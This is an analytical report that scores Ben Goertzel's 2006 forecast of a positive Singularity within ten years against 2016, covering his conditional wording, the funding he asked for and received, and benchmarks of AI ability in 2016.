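# Ben Goertzel's 2006 claim of "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", scored against 2016

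## What Goertzel claimed in 2006 and how it can be scored

In August 2006, Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher trained as a mathematician, told a futurist conference in Helsinki that machines smarter than people, and a good future with them, could plausibly arrive within ten years if society made a serious effort. He called the talk "Ten Years to a Positive Singularity", with the qualifier "If We Really, Really Try". The ten years ended in 2016. Scoring the claim requires more than checking whether this had happened by then, because Goertzel made the date conditional on that effort and, in the wording that survives, called it plausible rather than likely.

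In 2006 Goertzel was founder and chief executive of two software firms, Biomind and Novamente. Novamente was working on an AI design of the same name. *Speakers*, the TransVision06 conference's page of biographies, describes him as leading a team to develop and commercialise artificial general intelligence. The NESS (2024), a sceptics' organisation, credits him with popularising that term.

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) means AI that can achieve complex goals across many environments and carry what it learns from one to another, at roughly human level or above. Narrow AI does one kind of task well and cannot transfer the skill. Goertzel (2007) had explained the difference in a lecture in Vermont on 20 July 2006, four weeks before Helsinki. He said that in practice an AGI is a system that can reflect on itself and learn and adapt creatively, and he complained that researchers had done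 very little work on AGI because narrow AI was easier. IEET's *Nine Years to a Positive Singularity* (2008) summarizes a talk he gave the following year, in which he still set a high standard, asking for a machine that understands what it is, that it exists, and that there are other beings it can deal with. A program that only beat people at a list of separate tests would not have met that standard.

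The Singularity is a period in which machines smarter than humans drive change too fast for people to follow. Vinge (2010), a novelist and computer scientist who did much to spread the idea, describes people creating, or becoming, creatures who surpass humans in every intellectual and creative respect in *The Technological Singularity*. Goertzel, in *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, emphasizes speed, describing an interval in which important technological change comes so fast that an individual mind can no longer follow it even in outline. By a positive Singularity he meant one that turns out well for humans and other sentient beings. The positive Singularity in the title of the Helsinki talk therefore requires that someone build an AGI, that the AGI set off runaway change, and that the change be benign. Without an AGI, the other two conditions do not arise.

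### The talk and its argument

TransVision is the conference series of the World Transhumanist Association, which promoted the use of technology to extend human abilities and lifespans. According to TransVision06 (2006), the Helsinki meeting ran from 17 to 19 August 2006 at the city's university, with human enhancement as its theme. Miah (2006), in *TransVision06*, announced two keynote speakers, William Sims Bainbridge of the US National Science Foundation and Aubrey de Grey, a Cambridge researcher on ageing. Goertzel's talk was shown as a video to a friendly audience. The conference chair, Ari Heljakka, ran a Finnish company that was developing robot software on the Novamente engine with Goertzel's firm, and the man who handled Novamente's press sat on the organising committee. These ties suggest that Goertzel was recruiting as well as predicting, though they have no bearing on whether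 his argument is sound.

Goertzel's argument relies on a story about George Dantzig, the mathematician later known for a standard method of solving optimisation problems. As a graduate student at Berkeley, Dantzig came late to a statistics lecture and copied two problems from the blackboard, thinking they were homework. He found them harder than usual but solved them, and only afterwards learned that they were well-known unsolved problems. Goertzel suggested that superhuman AI might be a similar problem, one that people fail to solve partly because they assume they can't.

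The anecdote is weak evidence. A reputation for difficulty can put people off, but the story doesn't show which hard problems are easier than they seem. Dantzig's two problems were within reach of one gifted student working alone. Many other students must have tried hard problems, equally unaware of their difficulty, and failed, but nobody retells those stories. At most, the anecdote supports not ruling something out too early, and it gives no reason to predict ten years rather than thirty.

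Goertzel's ten-year figure rests on a comparison with the Manhattan Project. The United States went from an organised bomb programme in 1942 to a working weapon in 1945 by concentrating money and scientists on one goal. If a society did the same for AGI, Goertzel argued, progress could be far quicker than the pace of a few poorly funded teams would suggest. The strength of the comparison depends largely on whether AGI in 2006 mainly needed engineering resources or new scientific ideas. The bomb largely needed engineering resources. Physicists had known about nuclear fission since the end of 1938, and by December 1942 a team in Chicago had produced a self-sustaining chain reaction. Goertzel had a candidate design in Novamente but no comparable demonstration. More money fairly reliably speeds up engineering, but its effect on work that still needs a new idea is much harder to predict.

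He also had to explain why he favored AI over other technologies. Transhumanists at the time had similar hopes for nanotechnology, which would build things atom by atom, and for biotechnology, but Goertzel judged AI the faster route. One reason to agree is that an AI project needs programmers and computers, and a failed experiment takes only an afternoon, while biologists wait for cells or patients and nanotechnologists must first make their tools. A machine smarter than its makers could then help with the other two fields. Goertzel's later talks make a similar case. IEET reports that he proposed raising young AI systems in virtual worlds, so that developers would not have to keep dealing with sensors and motors.

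Goertzel closed by saying he was not sure that a positive Singularity in ten years was possible, but he found it plausible. He added that it would not happen if people assumed it was impossible, but it might if they assumed it was possible and acted sensibly on that assumption.

### The surviving text and the deadline

All this comes from an essay that Goertzel wrote in 2010 and published in December 2014, in which he quotes the talk. Earlier versions existed. TransVision06's *Virtual Conference* (2006) directed visitors to raw video files of the talks and to slides from some of the speakers, and the organisers were planning a DVD. *Essays*, on Goertzel's website, lists a piece under the full title among his writings of 2005 to 2007. The Lifeboat Foundation's biography page, *Dr. Ben Goertzel*, mentions a 42-minute video called "Ten Yrs to the Singularity?", which may be the Helsinki recording.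 But the original recording and the early essay are now hard to find, so this report relies on the later wording. TransVision06's *Speaker abstracts* has no entry for the talk, and Goertzel's own list of recorded talks goes back only to February 2007.

That wording is not an exact transcript. In the closing passage, Goertzel cites his work on OpenCog as an example of the right attitude, but OpenCog, an open-source AGI project, did not exist in 2006. Goertzel (2010) recalls that Novamente and the Singularity Institute, a research nonprofit, gave the project its seed funding in 2008, and that it used code spun out of Novamente. Presumably he named Novamente in Helsinki and updated the line afterwards. He may have changed other lines too.

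The talk's title is well attested, including the condition "If We Really, Really Try". UgoTrade's *Artificial General Intelligence in Second Life* (September 2007) gives both halves of the title and places the talk about a year earlier. The broad argument (Dantzig, the Manhattan Project, AI as the quick route) very probably dates from 2006 too, since Goertzel presents it as what he told the conference, though no sentence of it should be treated as verbatim. It is less certain that he said in 2006 that ten years was plausible but not certain. That remark matters a good deal to the verdict, but no independent report from the time confirms it, and Goertzel prepared the essay four years into the decade, when a cautious phrase would have been useful to him. There is no sign that he added it later, but a judge should put more weight on the condition in the title, which other people recorded at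 the time.

At one point in the essay, Goertzel dates the talk to 2007, which would move the deadline to 2017. The slip is understandable, because he gave a sequel in September 2007 at the Singularity Summit, an annual conference that the Singularity Institute (now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, MIRI) helped to found. MIRI's list of past talks, *Singularity Summit*, gives the sequel's title as "Nine Years to a Positive Singularity – If We Really, Really Try". In October 2009, a blogger reporting live from that year's Summit for The New Atlantis (2009), a journal on technology and society, wrote that Goertzel told the audience he had given the "Ten Years" talk in 2006 and now had just seven years left. Ten years from 2006, nine from 2007 and seven from 2009 all end in 2016. Together with the conference's own dates, this makes the case for 2016 about as strong as it can be without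 the recording.

The countdown also shows how Goertzel understood his condition. "Ten years if we really try" could mean ten years from whenever the effort starts, in which case the estimate would have stayed at ten until someone funded the work. Instead, he counted down from 2006. If the great effort had not begun by 2009, "seven years left" was a bolder claim than the original, because it left less time for the same work. The blogger did note the caveat that it was ten years only "if we really tried", and a speaker warming up a crowd may not word things precisely. But anyone who treats the deadline as movable has to explain why Goertzel kept reducing the number of years left.

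### Ten years against Kurzweil's 2045

Many listeners would have compared the talk with the forecasts of Ray Kurzweil, the inventor whose book *The Singularity Is Near* had come out the year before. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) reports that Kurzweil forecast an AI that can do everything a human can for 2029, and the Singularity, when people multiply their intelligence a billionfold by merging with machines, for 2045. Goertzel knew the book well. Proulx (2007) lists a paper in which he responded to it and to one of its critics in the journal *Artificial Intelligence*.

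Goertzel says he and Kurzweil were answering different questions. Kurzweil gave the date he thought most likely, assuming existing trends continued, while Goertzel was guessing how fast a Singularity could happen if people chose to hurry. The two estimates are therefore compatible. Goertzel's other writing supports this account. In *The Hard Takeoff Hypothesis*, he extrapolates from trends and arrives at a Singularity around 2040 to 2060, a range that includes Kurzweil's 2045.

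Goertzel and Kurzweil were also closer than the twenty-nine years between their Singularity dates suggests. Goertzel's forecast first required AGI by 2016, only thirteen years before Kurzweil's date of 2029 for human-level AI. Kurzweil then allowed another sixteen years before the Singularity, while Goertzel fitted both into his decade. 2016 also fell within the range given by Vinge, who wrote in 1993 that he would be surprised if the Singularity came before 2005 or after 2030, and who still held to that schedule in 2010.

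### Three readings and their tests

Taken as a plain forecast, the claim is that AGI, and a Singularity with it, would arrive by 2016. The running countdown encourages this reading, as does quoting the title without its second half. If no AGI existed by the end of 2016, the forecast missed, whatever the reason. An AGI that arrived on time but changed little, or changed things for the worse, would have been a partial hit.

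The title as Goertzel gave it supports a conditional forecast that AGI would arrive by 2016 if society made a serious effort. The forecast missed only if society made that effort and AGI still did not arrive. If society never made the effort, the decade provides no evidence about the probability of AGI given the effort, and the forecast should be scored as void, like a bet on a cancelled match.

If the effort Goertzel called for was never made, his prediction should be scored as void rather than as a success. Elementary logic counts "if A, then B" as true whenever A is false, but that rule would also credit a pessimist who had declared in 2006 that even a huge effort would fail, and neither prediction would have been tested. Voiding has a drawback, because a forecaster with a vague condition can always say that people did not try hard enough. That excuse should count only if the size of the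 effort was specified before the result was known, and "really, really try" specifies no amount of money or number of researchers.

The third possibility is that Goertzel was issuing a call to action and asserted only that ten years was possible. His closing words read most naturally this way. He wanted the audience to believe in the goal because he thought belief would help bring it about, which gave him a reason to name an exciting date. On this reading, the absence of AGI in 2016 does not refute the claim, and neither would its absence after a lavishly funded programme, since possible things often fail to happen. Scoring the claim as a miss would require proof that no effort, however large, could have worked in the time, and such proof is almost impossible to obtain. The claim is therefore compatible with nearly every outcome, so a listener can learn very little from it about which one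 to expect.

None of the three yields a numerical accuracy score. The usual measure for forecasts of this kind, the Brier score, takes the probability the forecaster gave, subtracts 1 if the event happened or 0 if it did not, and squares the result, so lower is better. In Helsinki, Goertzel said "plausible" and gave no probability. One listener might take the word to mean 5 percent and another 60. If the event did not happen, 5 percent would score an excellent 0.0025 and 60 percent a poor 0.36, and the difference would come entirely from the listener's interpretation. Goertzel did attach probabilities to some later restatements, but applying them to the 2006 claim would mean scoring a forecast he had not yet made. Even a long list of dated predictions leaves room for dispute. Kurzweil put his own accuracy at 86 percent in 2010, and *Machines of Loving Grace* notes that some independent estimates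 were much lower.

Of the three readings, the conditional one is best supported by words that others recorded at the time. The evidence for reading the claim as a call to action is mainly a passage that Goertzel had the chance to revise, and reading it as a plain forecast means ignoring half of his title. Scoring the conditional forecast requires knowing how much effort he had in mind and how much of it anyone made.

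## Whether the funding he asked for had arrived by 2016

Goertzel gave different estimates of what it would take to build AGI. In Helsinki he asked for an effort on the scale of a war. Within a few years he was asking for a few million dollars a year, and he once conceded that unpaid volunteers might manage it. Whether the funding arrived depends on which estimate is used.

### The shrinking price

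| Date | What would be enough | What it would buy |
| --- | --- | --- |
| July 2006 | "Enough funding", no sum given | AGI in five years from Novamente; 2020 as a general date |
| August 2006 | Effort on the scale of wars or television | A positive Singularity in ten years |
| 2008 (revised talk) | Trillions of dollars | A positive Singularity |
| About August 2008 | $1.5 million to $10 million a year | A proper test of his OpenCog design |
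| June 2009 | $3 million a year | An 80 percent chance of AGI in ten years |
| October 2010 | $25 million over five years | A toddler-level AGI |
| December 2013 | $80 million over eight years | A human-level AGI |

The July 2006 entry comes from the Vermont lecture, which Goertzel (2007) published the following winter. He said that Novamente could produce an AGI in five years if it got enough funding and everything went right. For computer-science methods in general he proposed 2020, admitting that he liked the ring of it. That date also assumed a concerted funding effort, which he said was not happening. Four weeks later, in Helsinki, he announced a deadline four years earlier than his date for the field as a whole. This fits his later account that ten years was what could be achieved with haste, not what he expected.

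A comparison with spending on wars and television implies enormous sums. The United States was spending roughly $100 billion a year on the Iraq war in 2006. The Manhattan Project cost about $2 billion at the time, or more than $20 billion in 2006 prices. Futurismic's *The AI Manhattan Project* repeated the Manhattan Project comparison in April 2007 and remarked that the head of an AI company probably had a vested interest in making it.

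By about August 2008, Goertzel was writing that funding on the scale of the Manhattan Project was unnecessary. He wrote this in a comment on a blog post first published on 26 August 2008, according to *[SEQ RERUN] Dreams of AI Design*. He thought his OpenCog design was reasonably likely to lead to a human-level AGI within three to ten years. He said $10 million a year for a decade would be ample to find out whether the design was good enough, and that with care and luck, $1.5 million a year might bring "amazing results" in three years. He conceded that he had no rigorous calculation behind the estimate, but said he would think the work about as worthwhile if it were wrong by a factor of five, and that only a factor of ten would give him pause. In the same discussion, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Singularity Institute, asked for up to $10 million a year and promised only that, with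 luck, he would be ready to start writing code in under a decade.

The comment also affects how to read the Helsinki talk. Goertzel wrote that, as far as he could recall, he had always assumed adequate funding when making projections about his own work. He wrote this eight years before the deadline, so he can't have made it up to excuse a missed prediction.

In a June 2009 interview with the website Next Big Future, Goertzel estimated the chances of AGI at two levels of funding. According to a summary on Centauri Dreams, a site about spaceflight, he gave an 80 percent chance of AGI within ten years with proper funding, which meant only $3 million a year. He gave a 70 percent chance of AGI within twenty years at existing funding levels, though the summary puts that figure at 80 percent too. That October, he closed his Singularity Summit talk by telling the audience that the work needed money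 and C++ programmers, according to The New Atlantis.

He worked out the October 2010 figure person by person. The team would have ten AI programmers, five people each on infrastructure, robotics and virtual worlds, a system administrator, two testers, a project manager and someone to look after the documentation. Goertzel himself, his long-time partner Cassio Pennachin and a business manager would bring it to 33. At $130,000 each, including overheads, they would cost about $4.3 million a year. Hardware and an office would bring that to about $5 million a year, or $25 million over five years. In Brazil or China, he thought $10 million to $13 million might be enough.

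A trillion dollars is 40,000 times $25 million, but the two sums were for different things. The trillion would fund a whole society's push towards a Singularity, by whatever route worked, while the $25 million would fund a single team to build Goertzel's own design as far as the level of a toddler, with adult intelligence still to come. He wrote in 2010 that his answer about the minimum team had hardly changed in five years, so he probably held both views when he spoke in Helsinki, rather than lowering the figure as the deadline approached.

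That shows he did not change his conditions afterwards, but it makes the Helsinki argument odd. If 33 people could get most of the way, society did not need to mobilise, and "really, really try" meant finding one rich donor.

The deadline also slipped in the later budgets. A five-year project starting in October 2010 would have ended in October 2015, leaving about a year to get from a toddler's mind to a superhuman one. Goertzel (2013), in *Jeffrey Epstein IV Foundation AGI Initiative R&D Funding Proposal*, asked for 80 staff and $80 million over eight years. The first five years, at about $9 million each, would produce a machine with the general intelligence of a child of three to five. That stage would now cost about $45 million, up from $25 million three years before. Even if the money had arrived at once, in December 2013, the human-level system was not due until the end of 2021, about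 five years after the 2016 deadline.

### What his own projects received

In July 2006 three people were working full time on Novamente, which had been a spare-time project since 2001. Goertzel estimated that the software was perhaps 40 percent complete. His company's customers, who included the US National Institutes of Health and Army intelligence, paid for data mining and language analysis, and none of them wanted to fund a system that could reflect on itself. The company had more than twenty people by September 2008, but headcount is a poor measure of its AGI spending. In 2010 Goertzel again estimated that about 40 percent had been implemented, this time of OpenCog's successor design, and explained that the team had mostly built the parts that client work needed.

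OpenCog's seed money in 2008 was small. According to *The Open Cognition Project*, a page on the project's wiki, the Singularity Institute paid for one full-time engineer and one part-time developer from January, and Google supported eleven students that summer. The page doesn't give the amount, but *SIAI* (2011), an amateur review of the institute's tax filings, shows that its three large donors together gave $323,000 in 2007 for all its activities. OpenCog's share was very likely only a fraction of that.

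Hong Kong's government then became the main backer. It provided 90 percent of the money for the OpenCog Hong Kong project (2011), which worked on a simple AGI prototype in a video game world, and private donors had to supply the rest. One was Jeffrey Epstein, the financier and convicted sex offender. Much about the grants is now public because records of his correspondence were recently released. Mycroft, in *Epstein funded AI pioneer, helped him get HK$8.9 million*, counted at least HK$8.9 million in government grants and at least US$113,000 from Epstein. Yeni Şafak's *Epstein funded Hong Kong AI research through disgraced financier's grants* (2026) converts the government money to about US$1.14 million. Goertzel, in *Goertzel vs Epstein*, put Epstein's total at about $360,000 over roughly seventeen years, including $100,000 in 2001, well before the Helsinki talk.

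This paid for a handful of programmers. OpenCog had five employees in 2013. A grant for 2013 and 2014 covered six programmers, according to a description by Goertzel reproduced on LittleSis, a database of influential people's connections. Late in 2013, he expected to have ten programmers in Hong Kong the following year.

Vashon Beachcomber's *After Epstein* (2026) reports Goertzel's recent estimate that his AI projects had drawn "many tens of millions of dollars, maybe up to $50 million", but this doesn't show that anything like the $25 million he asked for in 2010 reached OpenCog before the deadline. The estimate covers seventeen years, apparently from 2001 to about 2018, and probably includes some $36 million from a sale of digital tokens in December 2017.

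### What everyone else spent

Other people's AGI projects attracted far more money, though only towards the end of the decade. *Project PrimeAGi*, a fundraising deck for Goertzel's next venture that seems to date from about 2016, cites their funding as a reason to invest. Google had bought DeepMind, a London laboratory, for $500 million. Vicarious, a Californian start-up, had raised $40 million, and the entrepreneur Marek Rosa had put $10 million into his company GoodAI. Backers had committed $1 billion to OpenAI, a research laboratory founded in December 2015. Goertzel's team was asking for $6 million over three years to build a robot head that could hold a simple conversation, and now aimed to reach human-level AGI between 2025 and 2030.

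This list overstates how much research had taken place. Google's $500 million went to DeepMind's shareholders rather than to research. DeepMind's 2016 accounts are a better guide, showing staff costs of about $138 million. OpenAI's tax return for the same year shows spending of about $11 million, roughly 1 percent of the pledge. Still, DeepMind's staff costs that year exceeded Goertzel's whole eight-year budget by more than $50 million.

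Governments spent more, but on AI research in general. In October 2016 the White House reported that the US government had spent about $1.1 billion on unclassified AI research in 2015. That money covered work ranging from image recognition to robotics, and very little of it was directed at AGI.

### Did the condition hold?

Funding for a society-wide effort had not arrived by 2016. Federal AI research in 2015 cost about a hundredth of a year of the Iraq war at its 2006 rate. The strongest evidence to the contrary is company spending. The consultancy McKinsey estimated that large technology firms spent $20 billion to $30 billion on AI in 2016, about what the Manhattan Project cost in modern money. But these firms were competing to improve search, advertising, speech recognition and self-driving cars, not working toward a single goal as the Manhattan Project had. The new money mostly went to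 narrow AI, where Goertzel had complained in Vermont that the field was already putting its effort. The surge also came too late to pay for ten years of work by 2016.

A looser version of the funding condition would require only several well-funded teams pursuing AGI by any route. Goertzel could not fairly exclude teams that ignored his design, because the Helsinki argument did not depend on OpenCog, which did not yet exist, and in 2013 he called DeepMind promising. The condition held in part from 2014, when DeepMind gained Google's resources, and more fully by 2016, so it was at least partly met for two or three of the ten years. A judge who thinks a few years of good funding should have been enough could count the absence of AGI as mild evidence against him, but he never forecast results that quickly.

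His own team never had the money he asked for. The known Hong Kong grants, spread over four or five years, come to less than $300,000 a year. That is about a fifth of the lowest annual sum he named and a tenth of the $3 million from the 2009 interview. The true total was higher because Novamente and other donors also contributed, but the team had a staff of five to ten, far fewer than 33.

Between 1998 and 2001, Goertzel's earlier company, Webmind, had a 45-person AGI research team, larger than the one he asked for in 2010. By his own account it was well funded for a while, and he described the 2010 design as the same one he had been refining since about 1996. Webmind did not produce an AGI. He said the experience had taught his team a good deal, including what not to do, and computers were much slower then. Webmind falls outside the decade and cannot settle the 2006 forecast, but it is the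 closest thing to a test of the claim that a few dozen well-paid people would be enough, and its failure to produce an AGI should lower confidence in that claim.

Goertzel had spoken to a fair number of people who could have paid for the whole project. He said that many of them respected it but were not confident it would succeed, and he expected any academic expert they consulted to tell them that human-level AI was centuries away. Some potential donors doubted the forecast itself, and if their doubts had any basis, the lack of funding is weak evidence against the forecast.

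None of this changes the score for the Helsinki claim. The title made the 2016 forecast conditional on a serious effort by society. Society did not make that effort, so the forecast is void.

### What the 2009 probability would score

Goertzel's 80 percent estimate from the 2009 interview had a deadline of 2019, so it can be scored if its funding condition was met. A judge might decide that it was, because DeepMind alone was spending many times $3 million a year. No AGI had arrived by 2019, so the outcome counts as 0 and the Brier penalty is 0.8 squared, or 0.64. If an AGI had arrived, the penalty would have been 0.2 squared, or 0.04. An estimate of 50 percent would have scored 0.25 either way. If the judge instead decides that the $3 million had to reach Goertzel's own team, the condition failed and there is no score. The second decision is better, because he was estimating his own project's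 chances, and a rival's budget does not test whether his design would have worked.

His twenty-year forecast is harder to set aside because it assumed no new money, so a shortage of funding would not excuse a miss. It runs until 2029, but it also implies probabilities for earlier dates. If the chance of success is the same every year, a 70 percent chance over twenty years leaves a 30 percent chance of no AGI at the end. The chance of having none after ten years is the square root of 0.3, or about 0.55. That puts the chance of AGI by 2019 at about 45 percent, for a penalty of about 0.2. With the 80 percent figure, the chance by 2019 is about 55 percent and the penalty about 0.3. Goertzel could reply that he expected progress to speed up, so that most of the probability fell in the second decade.

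## What AI could and could not do in 2016

Nobody had built an AGI by the end of 2016, so the Helsinki claim, taken as a plain forecast, was a miss. How far it missed still matters. If the machines of 2016 were close to AGI, Goertzel had read the field better than most of his critics, and a bit more money might have made him right. Two sources from his own circle help measure the gap: a survey of AGI researchers that he helped run in 2009, and the roadmap that the OpenCog project published around the start of 2011.

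### Conversation and schoolwork

Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel (2010), in *How Long Till Human-Level AI?*, asked 21 people at the AGI-09 conference in Washington when AI would reach four milestones: passing the Turing test, solving problems as well as a third-grade pupil, doing Nobel-quality science and surpassing human intelligence. Goertzel helped choose these milestones, so he would have little reason to object to them as a standard.

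A program passes the Turing test if it can converse well enough to be taken for a human. The best-known attempt came in 2014, when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman convinced a third of the judges at a London event that it was human. Each judge had only five minutes with it, and it posed as a thirteen-year-old Ukrainian boy, which gave it an excuse for its ignorance and poor English. *Moving Beyond the Turing Test with the Allen AI Science Challenge* (Schoenick, Clark and colleagues, 2016) points out that programs that simply retrieve sentences can fool people in some versions of the test. No program in 2016 could have passed as human for long with a questioner who knew what to ask.

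Better evidence on schoolwork comes from a competition run by the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, where Schoenick and her co-authors worked. Between October 2015 and February 2016, 780 teams built software to answer multiple-choice science questions for eighth-graders, aged thirteen or fourteen. The final test had 2,583 real questions, which the organisers hid among thousands of artificial ones to stop teams from cheating by answering by hand. With four options per question, guessing would score 25 percent. A plain search of Wikipedia scored 40.7 percent, and the winner, Chaim Linhart, scored 59.31 percent.

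Linhart estimated that looking things up could account for up to 55 points of his score. Most of the rest came from clues in how the questions were written, such as the length of the answers. All three winning programs got one question wrong that asked what scientists can learn from earthquakes about the planet's history. The correct answer was that the continents keep moving, but another option said that the dinosaurs died out about 65 million years ago, which is true but unrelated to earthquakes. A program that only looks for statements matching its textbooks has trouble rejecting that option. The winners thought that scoring 80 percent or more would require reasoning about the science.

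An eighth-grade exam is harder than the third-grade milestone, so failing it doesn't prove that a program would fail the easier one. Passing wouldn't have settled much either, since one of the AGI-09 respondents had warned that better language processing might get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as a third-grader. Something like this happened later at the eighth-grade level. *From 'F' to 'A' on the N.Y. Regents Science Exams* (2019) reports a system that scored over 90 percent on New York's eighth-grade questions, excluding those with diagrams.

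The Winograd Schema Challenge, first held in 2016, tested everyday common sense. For example, in "John took the water bottle out of his backpack so that it would be lighter," "it" refers to the backpack. Replacing "lighter" with "handy" makes "it" refer to the bottle. The grammar is the same in both cases, so a reader has to know something about bags and bottles to tell which one "it" means. The first round used similar pronoun puzzles, mostly from published writing, including one from the picture book *Sylvester and the Magic Pebble*.

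Davis, Morgenstern and Ortiz report in *The First Winograd Schema Challenge at IJCAI-16* that six programs from four teams entered and got between 32 and 48 percent right. The best score rose to 58 percent after the organisers corrected faulty punctuation in the input. People scored above 90 percent, which was also the mark a program needed to reach. Guessing is right half the time with two candidates and a third of the time with three, so most of these programs did little better than chance. No entrant qualified for the second round, and the organisers didn't hold it.

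None of the big AI companies entered, so the results may understate what the best laboratories could have done. But the gap between 58 and 90 percent is large, and third-grade schoolwork depends on that kind of common sense, so the third-grade milestone was almost certainly out of reach in 2016.

### Superhuman at one task

No machine had done Nobel-quality science either. Some machines had passed the human level, but each only at its own task. The most famous was DeepMind's AlphaGo, which played the Go champion Lee Sedol in Seoul in March 2016. Lee was a 9-dan professional with 18 world titles, according to Google. AlphaGo won four games to one (Hassabis, 2016, *AlphaGo's ultimate challenge*). Lee won the fourth game and resigned the fifth after 280 moves. Many people had expected such a victory to take another ten years.

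AlphaGo combined two neural networks with a search program. One network proposed promising moves, having learned from about 30 million positions in human games and then improved by playing against itself. The other estimated which side was winning. The search program used both to look ahead. John Langford, a researcher at Microsoft, thought the press was too excited. In *Alphago Is Not the Solution to AI* he noted that researchers had known for a decade that this kind of search, which judges a position by playing out many games from it, works unusually well for Go. It was unclear whether the method would work as well even for other board games. DeepMind's separate system for Atari video games did poorly on about a quarter of them, and Langford suspected that it explored too locally to find strategies whose reward came much later. He considered this only one of several large problems that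 remained before what he would call real AI.

In 2013, Goertzel ranked a Go-playing program above Watson, the IBM system that had won the quiz show *Jeopardy!* in 2011, as an AGI achievement. In 2016, when AlphaGo had just beaten one of the best Go players in the world, he called it narrow AI. The two judgements are compatible, because a program can be a bigger step than Watson and still be narrow. The second also fits the definition he gave in Vermont in July 2006, since AlphaGo could not use what it had learned about Go to play chess or discuss the match. He had a reason to judge AlphaGo generously, because it was the best candidate anyone could have offered for fulfilling his forecast, which was about to expire.

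In 2016, machines matched or nearly matched people at speech recognition. Xiong, Droppo and colleagues (2016), in *Achieving Human Parity in Conversational Speech Recognition*, tested Microsoft's system on recorded telephone calls from Switchboard, in which strangers discuss a set topic, and CallHome, in which friends and relatives talk about whatever they like. To get a human score, the researchers added the recordings to the weekly workload of a commercial transcription firm without saying what they were. One transcriber typed each segment and a second corrected it. On Switchboard, the people got 5.9 percent of words wrong and the machine 5.8 percent. On CallHome, the people got 11.3 percent wrong and the machine 11.0 percent. These figures come from the February 2017 revision of the paper.

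Whether this was parity depends on which people the machine has to match. Professionals doing routine work are a fair comparison for a commercial product, but they aren't the best humans can do. Xiong and his co-authors themselves cite error rates of 4.1 to 4.5 percent for extremely careful transcription of a similar test set. IBM researchers reported a new machine record on Switchboard in *English Conversational Telephone Speech Recognition by Humans and Machines* (2017), but denied that anyone had reached parity, because experts they had asked to work carefully made fewer errors than Microsoft's transcribers.

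Translation also improved sharply. *Google's Neural Machine Translation System* (2016) compares a new neural network with the company's older system, which translated phrase by phrase. Bilingual raters scored translations of 500 sentences in each of six language directions from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). From English to Spanish, the old system averaged 4.89, the new one 5.43 and human translators 5.50. From Chinese to English, the averages were 3.69, 4.26 and 4.64.

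The paper's headline figure, a cut in translation errors of about 60 percent, measures how much of the gap between the old system and human translators the new one closed. For Chinese to English, the gain of 0.57 is about 60 percent of the original gap of 0.94. For English to Spanish, the new system closed 87 percent of the gap. The test used fairly simple, isolated sentences from Wikipedia and news sites. Google's researchers left longer passages and especially difficult cases for later work, so the test would not have penalized a system for losing track of a pronoun from one sentence to the next.

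That may explain why machines could translate and transcribe so well in 2016 but failed on the example of the donkey and his wart. A translator can often carry an ambiguity into the other language without resolving it, and a transcriber only has to identify the words. AI in 2016 had therefore reached none of the four milestones. It had surpassed the human level in Go, but the survey meant far more than that by superhuman intelligence.

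### OpenCog against its own roadmap

OpenCog's roadmap scheduled "full-on human level AGI" for 2019 to 2021, after a series of earlier stages, and a self-improving system for 2021 to 2023. That put human-level AI three to five years after the Helsinki deadline, as Goertzel's 2013 funding proposal later did. Anyone who read the roadmap in 2011 would have known not to expect an AGI from OpenCog by 2016.

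The stage for 2015 and 2016 included scientific inference and theorem proving. The project had done at least some research on scientific inference. *Differentiable Probabilistic Logic Networks* (2019) cites a 2015 conference paper by Goertzel and others on "speculative scientific inference", which combined OpenCog's logic engine with a program that evolves patterns to fit data. That counts as work towards the item, but a conference paper is far from a system that routinely reasons about science.

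There is less to report on theorem proving. In December 2016, Alex (2016), a newcomer to the OpenCog mailing list, asked in *Can AGI be of help for solving mathematical and engineering problems?* whether a system like OpenCog could prove theorems at all. He had read in one of Goertzel's books that theorem proving and scientific data analysis would probably run more efficiently outside OpenCog's main cognitive cycle. One user's question is weak evidence, but it suggests that OpenCog had no well-known success in theorem proving. If the book is right, theorem proving and data analysis were also poor tests of the general intelligence the project was meant to build.

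OpenCog's demonstrated abilities in 2016 were much more basic. In late July, Goertzel (2016), in *Language learning from simple robot head experience*, told a mailing list that a "reasonably reliable" version of a robot head controlled by OpenCog, capable of simple verbal and nonverbal exchanges, was perhaps a month away. He proposed spending the following nine to twelve months teaching it language from experience, starting with sentences such as "Bob is looking at Ben". The robot could not yet tell where someone was pointing or whether a person had sat down. He said progress towards a version that outside developers could easily use was clear from the inside but "slow and laborious".

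A few days later Goertzel posted a video of OpenCog doing elementary reasoning in conversation. In *OpenCog doing some basic reasoning via natural language* he called it "simple but it's a milestone of system integration", since logic, language and the detection of emotional tone now ran together in the robot's software. He later said the logic in that year's robot demonstrations was trivial. OpenCog had therefore fallen far short of the stage planned for 2015–2016. In 2010 Goertzel had allowed five years for a toddler-level mind, but in 2016 his team was still preparing to teach the robot its first sentences.

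### How far off the experts thought AGI was

Goertzel's prediction was already unusually optimistic in 2006. A month before his Helsinki talk, Dartmouth College held AI@50, a conference on 13–15 July to mark the field's fiftieth anniversary. One of its aims was to project where AI was going (Moor 2006, *The Dartmouth College Artificial Intelligence Conference*). A poll there asked when computers would be able to simulate every aspect of human intelligence. According to AI Impacts' *AI@50 Survey*, 41 percent answered "more than 50 years" and another 41 percent "never", so at most 18 percent chose an earlier date.

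The poll was informal, and nobody knows how many people took part. Many were probably students. Some may have understood "every aspect" to include consciousness, which would have pushed them towards "never". The pessimists looked right in 2016, but so would anyone who had predicted twenty years. Ten years was too short to confirm their actual answers. "More than 50 years" can't be confirmed before 2056, and progress since 2016 has made it look much less likely.

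*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (Grace, Salvatier and colleagues, 2017) reports a better survey. It went to 1,634 researchers who had published at two leading machine-learning conferences, and 352 replied in May and June 2016. The survey defined high-level machine intelligence as machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, without help. On average, the researchers gave it a 10 percent chance within nine years and a 50 percent chance within 45. That definition is stricter than Goertzel's AGI, which needs only roughly human ability and doesn't have to be cheap, so the researchers would probably have given earlier dates for his.

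Their answers were also unstable. When Grace and her co-authors asked some of them about the automation of all occupations, a logically similar question, the 50 percent date moved from 45 years away to 122. The figures can't establish when AGI will come, but they show that the people whose methods produced the successes of 2016 did not think it was near.

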